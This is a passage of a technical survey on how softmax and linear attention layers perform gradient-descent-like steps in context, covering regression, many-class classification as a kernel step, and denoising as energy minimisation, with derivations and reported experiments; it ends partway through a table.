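When the input coordinates are correlated, a multiple of the identity is no longer the best matrix for comparing inputs. He and colleagues trained two heads on five-dimensional inputs whose coordinates $i$ and $j$ have covariance $0.5^{|i-j|}$. The heads were again opposite, with $\pm\gamma\,\Omega$ in place of $\pm\omega I$, where $\gamma$ is small and $\Omega$ is a positive definite matrix. The same softmax expansion gives a debiased gradient step preconditioned by $\Omega$.

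The best preconditioner for a plain gradient step is the one Ahn and colleagues found for linear attention, with $d\sigma^2/n$ added to the denominator of each step size to allow for the noise. At this prompt length it still differs slightly from the inverse input covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, which is non-zero only on the diagonal and directly next to it. Like the best preconditioner, the trained $\Omega$ had small non-zero entries two places from the diagonal. He and colleagues conjecture that training finds this preconditioner, but they have no proof.

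The number of heads matters more when each example has several answers. He and colleagues tested examples with two answers that depended on different but overlapping sets of inputs. Four heads split into two pairs, and each pair took a gradient step for one answer using only that answer's relevant inputs. With three heads, one was a negative head for the first answer and a positive head for the second, and the layer still approximated both steps. With only two heads, the layer had to use the same scores for both answers, so it could not restrict each step to the relevant inputs.

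More generally, a softmax layer with twice as many heads can approximate any linear-attention layer if the tokens average to zero. Each linear head becomes a pair of softmax heads with small, opposite scores.

### A single head on a long prompt

One head suffices if the prompt is long and the inputs are normal, even if the scores are not small. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and the prompt is so long that averages over the examples equal their expected values. The head weights each input $x$ by $e^{\omega x^\top x_q}$. Multiplying the normal density by this weight and completing the square gives

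$$e^{-\frac12\|x\|^2+\omega x^\top x_q}\;\propto\;e^{-\frac12\|x-\omega x_q\|^2}.$$

The weighted inputs again follow a normal distribution, now with mean $\omega x_q$, which is linear in the query for every $\omega$. If the answers are $w^\top x$ plus independent noise, the head predicts $\mu\omega\,w^\top x_q$. This is one gradient step from zero on the expected squared error, with step size $\mu\omega$. For inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the weighted mean is $\omega\Sigma x_q$, and the prediction is again a gradient step. The mean answer goes to zero as the prompt grows, so a second head isn't needed to cancel it.

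Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, extend this calculation to elliptical distributions. These are the distributions that result from stretching a rotationally symmetric one with a linear map $B$. The normal distribution is one case, and others have heavier or lighter tails. Let the tokens $z_j$ follow such a distribution with $\Sigma=BB^\top$. The tokens need not be independent, but their statistics must stay the same along the prompt, and long-run averages must converge to expected values. Subject to conditions that keep the averages finite, Xu and Fang prove that with probability 1

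$$\sum_j a_j\,Vz_j\;\longrightarrow\;\gamma(z_q)\;V\Sigma K^\top Q\,z_q,$$

where $\gamma(z_q)$ is a positive number.

The proof first assumes that the token distribution is rotationally symmetric. The weights depend only on how far each token extends along the vector $p=K^\top Qz_q$, so rotating the tokens around $p$ changes neither the distribution nor the weights. The weighted mean must therefore lie along $p$, and it points in the same direction as $p$ because tokens that extend further that way get more weight. Stretching the tokens with $B$ changes the direction from $p$ to $BB^\top p=\Sigma p$, and multiplying by $V$ gives the result.

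To apply the theorem to regression, Xu and Fang choose $Q$ and $K$ to extract the input and $V$ to extract the answer. The limit is then the covariance between answers and inputs, multiplied by $x_q$ and $\gamma$. A gradient step from zero on the expected squared error gives the same vector up to a positive factor. They conclude that one softmax head "is a single step of population gradient descent", where "population" means the loss is an expected value over the distribution rather than an average over the examples.

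The factor $\gamma$ is the same for every query only if the inputs are normally distributed. This claim is weaker for other inputs because $\gamma$ can depend on the query. Different queries may then get different step sizes, in which case no single updated weight vector produces all the predictions. Xu and Fang also state many of their results in terms of direction, which is informative if each answer is a vector. If the answers are single numbers, agreement in direction means only that the prediction has the right sign.

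The match can fail altogether for other input distributions. If the coordinates are independent and uniform between $-1$ and 1, as in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the weighted mean of a coordinate levels off as the query grows. With $\omega=3$, it is 0.099 for a query coordinate of 0.1 and 0.67 for a query coordinate of 1. The second mean is less than seven times the first, whereas a linear response would make it ten times as large. Two heads with small scores avoid this problem because the expansion of softmax does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

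### How fast a long prompt approaches the limit

Xu and Fang prove that the expected squared distance between the weighted mean of $n$ tokens and its limit is at most

$$C\,\tau\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the tails of the distribution, and $\tau$ measures how strongly tokens depend on earlier ones, with $\tau=1$ for independent tokens. The trace of $\Sigma$ is the sum of the coordinates' variances, so more dimensions require longer prompts.

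The bound holds only for queries whose scores, divided by the square root of the key dimension, have a variance of at most 1. If inputs and queries are standard normal and $K$ and $Q$ extract the input unchanged, this variance equals the squared length of the query divided by $d$. Its average is 1, and a little over half of the queries meet the condition. Larger scores concentrate the attention on a few extreme examples, so the weighted mean converges more slowly.

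*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, first posted in December 2025, bounds the average error over all queries, including those with large norm. It treats the prompt as a probability distribution over tokens, so one formula covers finite and infinite prompts. For normal tokens with mean $m$ and covariance $\Gamma$, the output on an infinite prompt is exactly $Vm+V\Gamma K^\top Qz_q$. The expected squared distance from this limit falls at least as fast as $\log n$ divided by a power of $n$. The power depends on the dimension and the attention matrices and can be well below 1, so the guarantee can be much weaker than $1/n$.

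Xu and Fang's simulations used weights set by hand, without any training, and 16-dimensional normal inputs with four noise-free answers per example. Averaged over 512 tasks, the output approached the predicted gradient step in direction and size, and matched it almost exactly after a few hundred examples. They also stacked eight such layers with a step size of 0.01 and compared the result with eight gradient steps. This second test is less demanding than it sounds, because eight steps of that size cover less than 8% of the distance to the solution.

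The December 2025 paper proves that the gradients for a softmax head also approach those for linear attention as the prompt gets longer, and then reuses the convergence theorem for linear attention. From a suitable small initialisation, training a single softmax head on sufficiently long prompts brings its error as close as desired to the best possible value. The inputs may be correlated, and the KQ matrix approaches a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the limit. The theorem does not give the required prompt length.

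### Why a second head still helps

For normal inputs, a kernel regressor's prediction is linear in the query when the prompt is long. This reconciles these limits with the finding that one head acts as a kernel regressor and only two heads take a gradient step. The single head that He and colleagues trained on 40 examples has $\mu\omega\approx0.74$, so on a very long prompt it would take a gradient step of size 0.74. Their trained pair of heads would take a step of size 0.887. On short prompts, the single head and the pair differ mostly in variance.

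With a single head, reducing one source of variance increases another. If $\omega$ is small, $\mu$ must be large to keep the step long enough, but $\mu$ also multiplies the mean answer. With 40 examples, the mean answer typically differs from zero by about 0.17. A single head with $\omega=0.13$ would need $\mu\approx7$, which multiplies that difference into an error of more than 1, as large as a typical answer. If $\omega$ is large, the attention weight is concentrated on only a few examples. At $\omega=0.52$, the weighted average for a typical query is about as noisy as a plain average of 10 examples instead of 40.

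Under the approximate loss, the variance of a single head with a given step size is proportional to $e^{d\omega^2}/\omega^2$. This is smallest at $\omega=1/\sqrt d$, an optimum that Chen and colleagues had derived in 2024. For $d=5$ this optimum is 0.45, close to the trained value of 0.52. At its optimum, a single head has $e\approx2.7$ times the variance of two opposite heads with very small $\omega$, so it needs about 2.7 times as many examples to reach the same error. With 40 examples, the formula gives a minimum error, excluding noise, of 0.27 for one head and 0.12 for two. The two-head value is slightly below the exact 0.143 for the debiased step.

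He and colleagues describe the difference more strongly, as between a nonparametric predictor and a parametric one, and write that the second head improves the "statistical rate". For normal inputs, however, their formula gives the same rate for one head and two. If the layer is retrained for each prompt length, both errors fall in proportion to $d/n$, and the second head improves only the constant.

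The two papers also seem to disagree about whether softmax or linear attention is better. In the December 2025 paper's experiments, which used nearly the same set-up, linear attention consistently had the lower error, though the margin narrowed as the prompts grew. Those experiments tested each layer on prompts of the length used in its training, whereas He and colleagues kept the training length at 40 and varied only the test length, which puts linear attention at a disadvantage because its scaling is fixed.

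## Softmax attention on many classes as a kernel gradient step

A language model picks each next word from a fixed vocabulary, so its training task is closer to classification with many classes than to regression. Dragutinović and colleagues study a single softmax head on a small task of this kind and find that it can take a gradient step in a transformed space, with a step size that varies by query.

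Each prompt has its own $C$ class vectors, drawn at random from the unit sphere. Every input also has length 1 and belongs to the class whose vector is nearest. The prompt contains equally many examples of each class but not the class vectors. A label $y_i$ is a list of $C$ numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The tokens have the same stacked format as in regression. The layer writes $C$ numbers, called logits, in place of the query's missing label, and a final softmax outside the attention layer turns them into class probabilities.

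### The first step on the cross-entropy loss

The usual loss for many classes is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A linear model has a weight matrix $W$ and predicts the probabilities $p_i=\operatorname{softmax}(W^\top x_i)$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\,(p_i-y_i)^\top.$$

At $W=0$ every class has probability $1/C$. After one step of size $\eta$, the logits for the query are

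$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i-\tfrac1C\mathbf 1\Bigr)\,x_i^\top x_q,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. The term with $1/C$ changes all the logits by the same amount, so the final softmax cancels it and leaves $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$. Linear attention can compute this with the same matrices as in regression. As in regression, a first step from zero leaves the loss ambiguous: the squared error with the same labels gives identical logits.

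Because the classes are equally large, each logit is proportional to the inner product of the query with the mean input of that class. This rule is crude, since even a query that coincides with a context example can get the wrong label if many fairly close examples of another class outweigh it. A linear model could label every input correctly, because the nearest class vector also has the largest inner product with the input. Its matrix $W$ would have the class vectors as its columns, but one gradient step from zero does not reach this matrix.

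### The same step in a kernel's feature space

A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs as an inner product, $\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(x')$. The map $\varphi$ turns each input into a longer vector of features, and the space of these vectors is the kernel's feature space. For a single number $x$, the features $(1,\sqrt2\,x,x^2)$ give the kernel $(1+xx')^2$. A linear model of these features can fit a parabola, which a linear model of $x$ cannot.

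Replacing $x$ with $\varphi(x)$ in the previous derivation changes only the inner product at the end. One step from zero now gives the logits

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,k(x_i,x_q).$$

The features have disappeared from the formula, which is useful because some kernels need infinitely many of them. In that case it is easier to take the iterate to be a function $f$ that returns the logits for any input. Functional gradient descent updates this function directly:

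$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,k(x_i,x),\qquad p_i=\operatorname{softmax}(f(x_i)).$$

Each example raises the logit of its own class and lowers the others, in proportion to the current error on that example. The same change applies to other inputs, scaled by their similarity to the example.

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) had already derived such a step for the squared error in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*. They proved that when the attention weights equal $k(x_i,x_q)$, each layer in a stack takes exactly one step, for any kernel and any examples. When the kernel is the plain inner product, their construction reduces to the one for linear attention.

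Softmax weights do not form a kernel, because a kernel is symmetric and the softmax denominator depends on which token is being updated. Cheng and colleagues noted that this denominator is the only difference between softmax attention and a functional gradient step with the kernel $e^{x^\top x'/\sigma^2}$. In their experiments, which used labels generated from that kernel, softmax with three layers was more accurate than unnormalised exponential weights on prompts of six or more examples. With five or more layers and only six examples, the unnormalised weights did better. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the softmax algorithm needs fewer steps but uses the examples less efficiently.

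### Softmax as a Gaussian kernel with a variable step size

Dragutinović and colleagues take the denominator into account by making it part of the step size. They use the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, or bandwidth. For inputs of length 1,

$$k(x_i,x_q)=e^{-1/\sigma^2}\,e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}.$$

The first factor cancels in the softmax, so a head with scores $x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2$ has the attention weights $a_i=k(x_i,x_q)/\sum_jk(x_j,x_q)$. If its OV matrix multiplies the labels by a positive number $c$, the logits are

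$$c\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,y_i=\frac{\eta(x_q)}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,k(x_i,x_q),\qquad \eta(x_q)=\frac{c}{\frac1n\sum_j k(x_j,x_q)}.$$

This is a kernel gradient step from zero whose step size is $c$ divided by the query's average similarity to the examples. The step is therefore shorter where the examples are denser around the query.

Suppose a query's similarities to three examples of different classes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $c=3$. The logits are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and the predicted probabilities are 0.61, 0.25 and 0.14. For another query, all three similarities are ten times smaller. The softmax head makes the same prediction because its step size is ten times larger. A kernel step that kept the first query's step size would give probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, which are close to uniform.

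This head only partly matches ordinary gradient descent on the context examples, which uses the same step size for every query. The head's step size varies with the query, so its predictions do not all come from one model after one gradient step.

The assumption that inputs have unit length matters less, because without it the exponential is still a valid kernel and the head still takes a step in that kernel's feature space. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) shows that $e^{x^\top x'}$ is the Gaussian kernel multiplied by a factor for the length of each input. The query's factor cancels in the softmax, but an example's factor does not, so longer examples get more weight. Dragutinović and colleagues justify assuming unit length by pointing to layer normalisation.

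### Comparing trained layers with the kernel step

In the main experiment, they trained one softmax head on prompts with five classes and 100 examples in five dimensions, for two million steps with 2,048 prompts each. The control was the kernel step with the variable step size. They chose the kernel width and the constant $c$ by grid search for the lowest loss on 10,000 prompts.

They then ran both on 512 new prompts and compared the loss, the probability of the correct class, and the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. On each prompt, the two gave nearly equal values for all three. The alignment measures of von Oswald and colleagues also showed close agreement. A linear-attention layer matched an ordinary gradient step in the same way.

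The trained matrices resembled the construction, so Dragutinović and colleagues could read the two numbers off them. The width comes from the average diagonal entry of the part of the KQ matrix that compares inputs. To find $c$, they shifted each column of the label part of the OV matrix until its off-diagonal entries were close to zero, then averaged the diagonal entries. The shift doesn't affect the prediction because it changes all the logits equally.

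In three dimensions this gave $c=7.15$ and a width of about 0.30. An example 17 degrees away from the query gets 61% of the weight it would have at the query's own position, and one at a right angle gets almost none. Since the attention weights sum to one, no logit can exceed 7.15, so the layer never gives a class more than 99.7% probability. A kernel step with these values matched the trained layer well. Changing $c$ to 5 and widening the kernel by about a tenth made the two differ greatly.

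Training made the kernel narrowest in two dimensions, where many of the 100 examples lie close to any query. In higher dimensions, most examples are nearly perpendicular to the query, and the kernel became wider while $c$ grew.

The match was weaker in ten dimensions, where $c$ was still growing after six million training steps and the grid search put the best value at about 8,000. The expansion of softmax for small scores may explain this. With equally large classes, the constant part of the attention weights adds the same amount to every logit, and the final softmax removes it. A single head with a very wide kernel then approximates the linear gradient step, without the second head that regression needs. Only the ratio $c/\sigma^2$ affects this step, so training is only weakly pushed towards any one value of $c$.

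### What the kernel width and the step size contribute

Softmax attention has two advantages over linear attention on this task: training can adjust the kernel width, and the step size varies with the query. To separate their effects, Dragutinović and colleagues compared four models in two dimensions on prompts of different lengths.

| Model | Kernel width | Step size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
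| Linear attention | none | fixed | behind full softmax |
| Softmax with $\sigma=1$ | fixed | varies | little gain from the variable step |
| Kernel step | tuned | fixed | about as accurate as full softmax, higher loss |
| Full softmax | learned | varies | lowest loss |

The width accounts for almost all of the gain in accuracy. The variable step size mainly lowers the loss, by making the model more confident on easy queries and less confident on hard ones. This is partly due to the formula, in which a positive step size multiplies all the logits for a query by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. At equal width, the kernel step and the softmax head therefore always choose the same class, so a variable step size cannot improve accuracy.

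Another two-dimensional experiment placed queries in either the most crowded or the emptiest part of each prompt. No single fixed step size was best for both positions, whereas the softmax formula gave each position a step size suited to it. Queries in empty regions were also easier, since usually only one class lies nearby.

The design of these experiments somewhat favours the variable step size. For the second experiment, the team selected 3,996 prompts from a pool of 10,000 because their inputs were unevenly spread. The team also found that a constant approximates the variable step size worst in two and three dimensions. The benefit should be smaller where the best kernel is wide, because the average similarity then changes little from query to query.

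### Selection, elimination and memorisation

Training produced two strategies, depending on the random start. In the first, which Dragutinović and colleagues call selection, the head attends to the examples most similar to the query and raises the logits of their classes. In the second, elimination, it attends to the examples furthest from the query and lowers the logits of their classes. Selection emerged in most of the runs, which used 20 random starts per setting. Elimination was more common with few classes, where ruling out one class leaves few alternatives.

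Elimination reverses the signs of both the scores and $c$ in the formula for the logits, as the negative head did in the regression pairs. For small scores, selection and elimination approximate the same linear gradient step, but for larger scores they differ. Elimination in effect uses the similarity $-e^{-x^\top x'/\sigma^2}$, which is negative even between an input and itself. This similarity is not a kernel, because a kernel's $k(x,x)$ is the squared length of a feature vector and cannot be negative. The kernel-step derivation therefore explains selection but not elimination, which the team left for later study.

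An attention layer can also lose the kernel step during training. In another experiment, the researchers added a feed-forward network after the attention layer and reused a limited number of sets of class vectors throughout training. With two sets, the network appeared to memorise them immediately. With 4, 8 or 16, it first learned to classify from the prompt, then gradually lost that ability on new class vectors. With 512 or more, the ability lasted longer. In the run with 16 sets, the attention matrices resembled the kernel-step construction when in-context accuracy peaked, but not at the end of training.

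### The same formula as a weighted vote

The sum $\sum_i a_iy_i$ is also a vote in which each example adds to its own class a weight that depends on its similarity to the query. With Gaussian weights, this is the kernel regressor that Nadaraya and Watson described in 1964. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) compares this regressor with attention and points out that attention learns its measure of similarity from the answers, whereas the classical method uses only distances between inputs.

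The two descriptions agree because the model starts at zero. A gradient step normally weights each label by the current error, so examples the model already handles well contribute little. At zero, the model predicts $1/C$ for every class on every example, so the errors depend only on the labels, and correcting them amounts to counting the labels.

The close match in the experiments therefore cannot favour the gradient step over the weighted vote as a description. The control is itself a softmax head with two adjustable numbers. The comparison shows that training reduces the full matrices to these two numbers, but a weighted vote has the same two. The vote is also the simpler description of a single layer, because its weights sum to one by definition, while the gradient description needs a separate step size for each query to account for the softmax denominator.

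### A start other than zero

The vote and the gradient step give different results when the model starts with some predictions. Take two classes, A and B, and two examples equally similar to the query, one from each class. Suppose the starting model assigns the first example a 99% probability of A, but the second only a 20% probability of B. The vote is tied, but the gradient step multiplies the first label by an error of 0.01 and the second by an error of 0.8, so it moves the query's prediction strongly towards B.

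The closest evidence comes from regression tasks whose true weights have a non-zero mean, where Zhang and colleagues proved that linear attention falls short of one gradient step. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, found that adding heads does not close this gap, and that in $d$ dimensions, heads beyond $d+1$ add nothing. They match the gradient step with a modified layer that learns an initial guess for the query's answer during training.

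So in the case that would distinguish the two readings, linear attention needs either this change or an added feed-forward part to take a gradient step. Neither result covers softmax attention or classification.

### Several layers

The best defence of the gradient reading is the one von Oswald and colleagues gave for regression, that it also describes what later layers do. A second gradient step corrects the errors left by the first, so it needs the model's current prediction for every context example, whereas a second vote with the same weights would only count the same labels again.

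Regression layers can store the errors in place of the answers, but classification is harder because the errors depend on probabilities, which are a non-linear function of the logits. In *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024) designed a block that handles this non-linearity exactly. They represent each class by a learned vector instead of a one-hot vector. Each token has spare space for its current function value and the average class vector under its current prediction. One self-attention head updates the function value, and another erases the old average. A second attention layer then compares the function value with all the class vectors and computes the new average with softmax.

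Wang and colleagues trained versions of this model with unrestricted matrices and versions restricted to gradient steps, using 25 classes and 10 examples per prompt. Given enough training data, the two versions closely matched in accuracy and loss, with either one block or two. The unrestricted two-block model needed more than 25,000 training prompts, while the restricted one needed fewer than 5,000. Wang and colleagues also proved that, under symmetric inputs, the gradient-step matrices are a stationary point of the training loss, which means the gradient there is zero but the point need not be the minimum.

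The two-block result supports the gradient interpretation for a second step, which has no counterpart in a simple vote. But the architecture already contained the storage and extra attention layer that a second gradient step requires, and equal accuracy does not prove that the computation is the same. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) provides evidence from a less tailored task. It reports a gradient-based mechanism spanning several layers in models trained to predict the next element of synthetic sequences.

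Deep classifiers may follow neither description. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, extracted an explicit update rule from a multi-layer softmax transformer trained on many classes. To make this possible, they forced every layer to treat all features alike and all labels alike. Under this rule, each layer changes the examples, their labels and the query together, which tends to pull the classes apart. Plain functional gradient descent would leave the inputs unchanged.

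### Changing the stored iterate

Intervening inside the network would test the gradient interpretation more directly. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard method, activation patching. Researchers run a model on one input and store its internal vectors. They then run it on another input, replace one internal vector with the stored one, and observe how the output changes.

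The test needs at least two layers, because a single layer that starts at zero has no earlier prediction to replace. In a model like Wang and colleagues', one could replace the stored prediction for a context example with a confident, correct one. That example should then contribute almost nothing if the next layer takes a gradient step, but just as much as before if the layer takes a vote based on inputs and labels. In Zhang and Cao's format, replacing the stored classifier should shift attention to the examples that the new classifier gets wrong.

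Deleting the stored prediction would be weaker evidence, because the output might change merely because the deletion disrupted the model. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, measured both kinds of intervention on attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small language model. They scored sets of heads on how much of an effect disappeared when they zeroed the heads, and on how well swapped-in outputs reproduced the effect, with 1 as a perfect score on each. In one condition, a set of 12 heads scored 0.66 on removal and 0.76 on reproduction. Another set of 12 scored 0.70 and 0.65, so the two tests ranked the sets in opposite orders. A test of a stored prediction should therefore check both that deleting it stops the correction of earlier errors and that replacing it redirects the correction to the new errors.

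## Denoising, where the step moves the query token itself

In regression and classification, every context example comes with an answer, and the gradient step changes a model that maps inputs to answers. Attention can also take a gradient step without answers. In a denoising task, the context tokens are clean samples from some distribution, the query token is another sample with random noise added, and the layer has to estimate the query's clean value. The iterate is the query token itself, and the loss is an energy, a function that gives a number for each position the query token could take. The context tokens determine where this energy is low.

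### Attention as memory retrieval

This view goes back to the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of associative memory. The network stores a set of patterns and starts in a state that is a damaged copy of one of them. It updates this state repeatedly, lowering an energy function, until the state settles at a local minimum, ideally the original pattern.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version whose patterns $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and state $s$ are vectors of real numbers. Its update is

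$$s\;\leftarrow\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,x_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{\beta x_i^\top s}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j^\top s}}.$$

This is softmax attention with the state as the query and the patterns as both keys and values. The positive number $\beta$ multiplies the scores. Adding the usual query, key and value matrices turns the update into the attention formula of a transformer.

A classical Hopfield network can store only about 0.138 patterns per dimension, or 14 patterns in 100 dimensions. For random patterns of equal length, Ramsauer and colleagues proved that their version of the network can store a number that grows exponentially with the dimension. They also proved that if a pattern differs enough from all the others, one update from a nearby state almost reaches the point where repeated updates would settle. This suits a transformer, which normally applies each layer once. When several patterns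 are similar, the state can settle near their average. When no pattern stands out, it settles near the average of all the patterns.

Ramsauer and colleagues used these cases to describe the heads of trained transformers. Heads in the first layers mostly averaged over all tokens, and heads in higher layers over a subset. This shows how widely the heads spread their attention weights, but it does not test whether any head lowers an energy.

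### The energy and its gradient

The link between the update and an energy is the log-sum-exp function,

$$F(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\beta x_i^\top s}.$$

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its argument divided by the argument. Here the argument is a sum, and its $i$-th term has the gradient $\beta x_i\,e^{\beta x_i^\top s}$. The factor $\beta$ cancels, which leaves

$$\nabla F(s)=\frac{\sum_i e^{\beta x_i^\top s}\,x_i}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j^\top s}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,x_i.$$

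A softmax-weighted mean of the tokens is the gradient of a log-sum-exp function. Zhang and Cao's normalised step uses the same identity, with negative margins as the scores.

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, use the energy

$$E(s)=\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|s\|^2-F(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. With $\alpha=1$ this is the energy of Ramsauer and colleagues, apart from a constant. The first term stops the energy from falling without limit as $s$ gets longer. The second lowers the energy in directions where there are many context tokens.

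The gradient is $s/\alpha-\sum_i a_ix_i$, so a gradient step of size $\gamma$ gives

$$s_{\text{new}}=\Bigl(1-\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\Bigr)s+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,x_i.$$

If $\gamma=\alpha$, the first term vanishes and the new query is $\alpha\sum_i a_ix_i$. This is exactly the output of a softmax head with KQ matrix $\beta I$, OV matrix $\alpha I$ and no residual connection. The old query still affects the result through the attention weights.

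The step is large enough to erase the old iterate, but it never overshoots so far that it raises this energy. The method Ramsauer and colleagues used to derive the update explains why. The function $-F$ is concave, so its graph lies on or below its tangent at the current state. Replacing $-F$ with this tangent gives an upper bound that equals the energy at the current state. The bound is quadratic, and its minimum is at $\alpha\sum_i a_ix_i$. Moving there cannot raise the bound, so the new energy is at most the old energy.

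Not every attention head fits this description. Smart and colleagues point out that a head's output can be the gradient of some function only if the output's matrix of derivatives with respect to the query is symmetric. This condition holds when the KQ and OV matrices are scaled identities. It also holds when the OV matrix is a positive multiple of the transposed KQ matrix, but ordinary training does not enforce such a relation.

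### With a residual connection

A residual connection changes the output to $s+\alpha\sum_i a_ix_i$. This is still a gradient step of size $\alpha$, but on $-F$ alone, without the energy's quadratic term. This function usually has no minimum, because it keeps falling as $s$ moves further in the direction of a context token.

*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) extends this version to several heads, with one log-sum-exp term per head. Attention matches the optimisation step exactly if each head uses the same matrix for keys and values, and its output matrix is the transpose of its query matrix. Some language models trained with these restrictions, with hundreds of millions of parameters, performed as well as ordinary transformers. The restrictions therefore need not reduce performance much, although this does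 not show that unrestricted models learn to satisfy them.

In denoising, the extra copy of the query is usually unwanted. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, remove it with a second head whose matrices are all zero. That head has its own residual connection, so it returns the query unchanged, and the final output matrix subtracts as much of the query as needed.

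### Why one step can beat convergence

Suppose the clean values are $+1$ and $-1$, equally common, and the noise is normal with variance 1. The layer observes 0.5. By Bayes' rule, each clean value has a probability proportional to how likely it was to produce this observation:

$$P(+1\mid0.5)=\frac{e^{-(0.5-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(0.5-1)^2/2}+e^{-(0.5+1)^2/2}}=0.731.$$

The posterior mean, the average of the clean values weighted by these probabilities, is $0.731-0.269=0.462$. This estimate minimises the expected squared error.

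Attention gives the same number. With context tokens $+1$ and $-1$ and $\beta=1$, the scores are 0.5 and $-0.5$, the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is $\tanh(0.5)=0.462$. The energy's gradient at 0.5 is $0.5-0.462=0.038$, and subtracting it from 0.5 gives 0.462.

A second step gives $\tanh(0.462)=0.432$. The estimate is 0.305 after ten steps, about 0.12 after a hundred, and 0 in the limit. Every starting value converges to 0, so iterating to convergence discards the observation. For an observation of 0.5, the expected squared error rises from 0.79 after one step to 1 in the limit.

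The first step calculates the probabilities from the observation. The second step treats the resulting estimate as if it were a new observation with the same amount of noise, so it reuses the knowledge that clean values are $\pm1$ without any new data. In regression, repeated steps reduce the remaining errors on the same examples, but the energy in denoising does not measure the error of the estimate, so its minimum need not be a good estimate.

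Averaged over all observations in this example, the errors are as follows.

| Estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The observation itself | 1.00 |
| The limit of repeated steps | 1.00 |
| The nearer of the two clean values | 0.63 |
| Half the observation, the best linear estimate | 0.50 |
| One attention step | 0.45 |

Perfect memory retrieval would return the nearer clean value. It does worse than one step because it returns the same value for an observation of 0.1 as for one of 3, without accounting for uncertainty about which clean value is correct.

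The example lies exactly on a boundary that Gabet and colleagues worked out for two equally common clean points at the same distance from the origin. If the distance from their midpoint to either point is at most one standard deviation of the noise, repeated steps always lead to the midpoint. If it is larger, almost every start leads to one of two stable positions near the clean points. With a noise variance of 0.25, the best estimate from an observation of 0.1 is $\tanh(0.4)=0.380$, but repeated steps lead to 0.9993. The steps therefore sort observations into clusters and lose the information about how uncertain each one was.

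Smart and colleagues illustrate the same problem with 20 context tokens on a circle of radius 1 and a noise variance of 10. One step gives a good estimate, but further steps can move the token to a distant minimum that hardly depends on where it started.

### Which distributions a single head can denoise

The calculation extends to any set of clean tokens of equal length. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate and the context tokens replace the unknown distribution, the posterior mean weights each $x_i$ by its similarity to the query under a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$. As in classification, a softmax head with scores $x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2$ produces these weights. The layer therefore needs a KQ matrix of $I/\sigma^2$ and an OV matrix of $I$.

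Smart and colleagues prove that, with these matrices, the output converges with probability 1 to the true posterior mean as the context grows. The clean distribution can have any shape on a sphere around the origin, and the sphere's radius can differ between prompts. The noise variance must stay the same across prompts because the layer's parameters contain it.

This simple construction requires the clean values to have equal length. If they were 0 and 2, with noise of variance 1, the best estimate for an observation of 1 would be 1, by symmetry, but the attention scores would be 0 and 2, giving an output of 1.76. *DiScoFormer* (Ilin, Sushko and Krishna, 2025) shows that adding each token's squared length as an extra entry lets a head correct its scores. In this example, both scores then become 0 and the output is 1.

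### Three trained denoisers

Smart and colleagues trained single attention heads without residual connections on three families of distributions. Each prompt contained 500 clean tokens in 16 dimensions, drawn from its own randomly oriented distribution, and one noisy query. They initialised the matrices randomly and trained them to minimise the squared error of the estimate.

In the first task, the clean tokens follow a normal distribution with variance 2 in each direction within a random 8-dimensional subspace. The noise has variance 1 in all 16 dimensions. The best estimate projects the query onto the subspace, which removes the noise outside it, and then multiplies the result by $2/(2+1)=2/3$. Its expected squared error is 5.33, compared with 16 for returning either the noisy query or zero.

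Linear attention can perform this calculation if the context is long. The average of $x_ix_i^\top$ then approaches twice the projection matrix, so the layer needs $\alpha\beta = 1/3$. The energy here is quadratic. A second step would multiply the estimate by $2/3$ again and raise the error to 6.52, and repeated steps would shrink the estimate toward zero.

In the second task, the clean tokens are distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 in a random 9-dimensional subspace. In the third, they form eight clusters with centres at random points on the unit sphere and a variance of 0.02 around each centre. Both tasks use noise of variance 0.1. In all three tasks, training produced matrices close to scaled identities, as in the earlier cases without a preferred direction.

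| Task | Predicted scales | Trained scales |
|---|---|---|
| Subspaces, linear attention | $\alpha\beta=1/3$ | $\alpha\beta=0.327$ |
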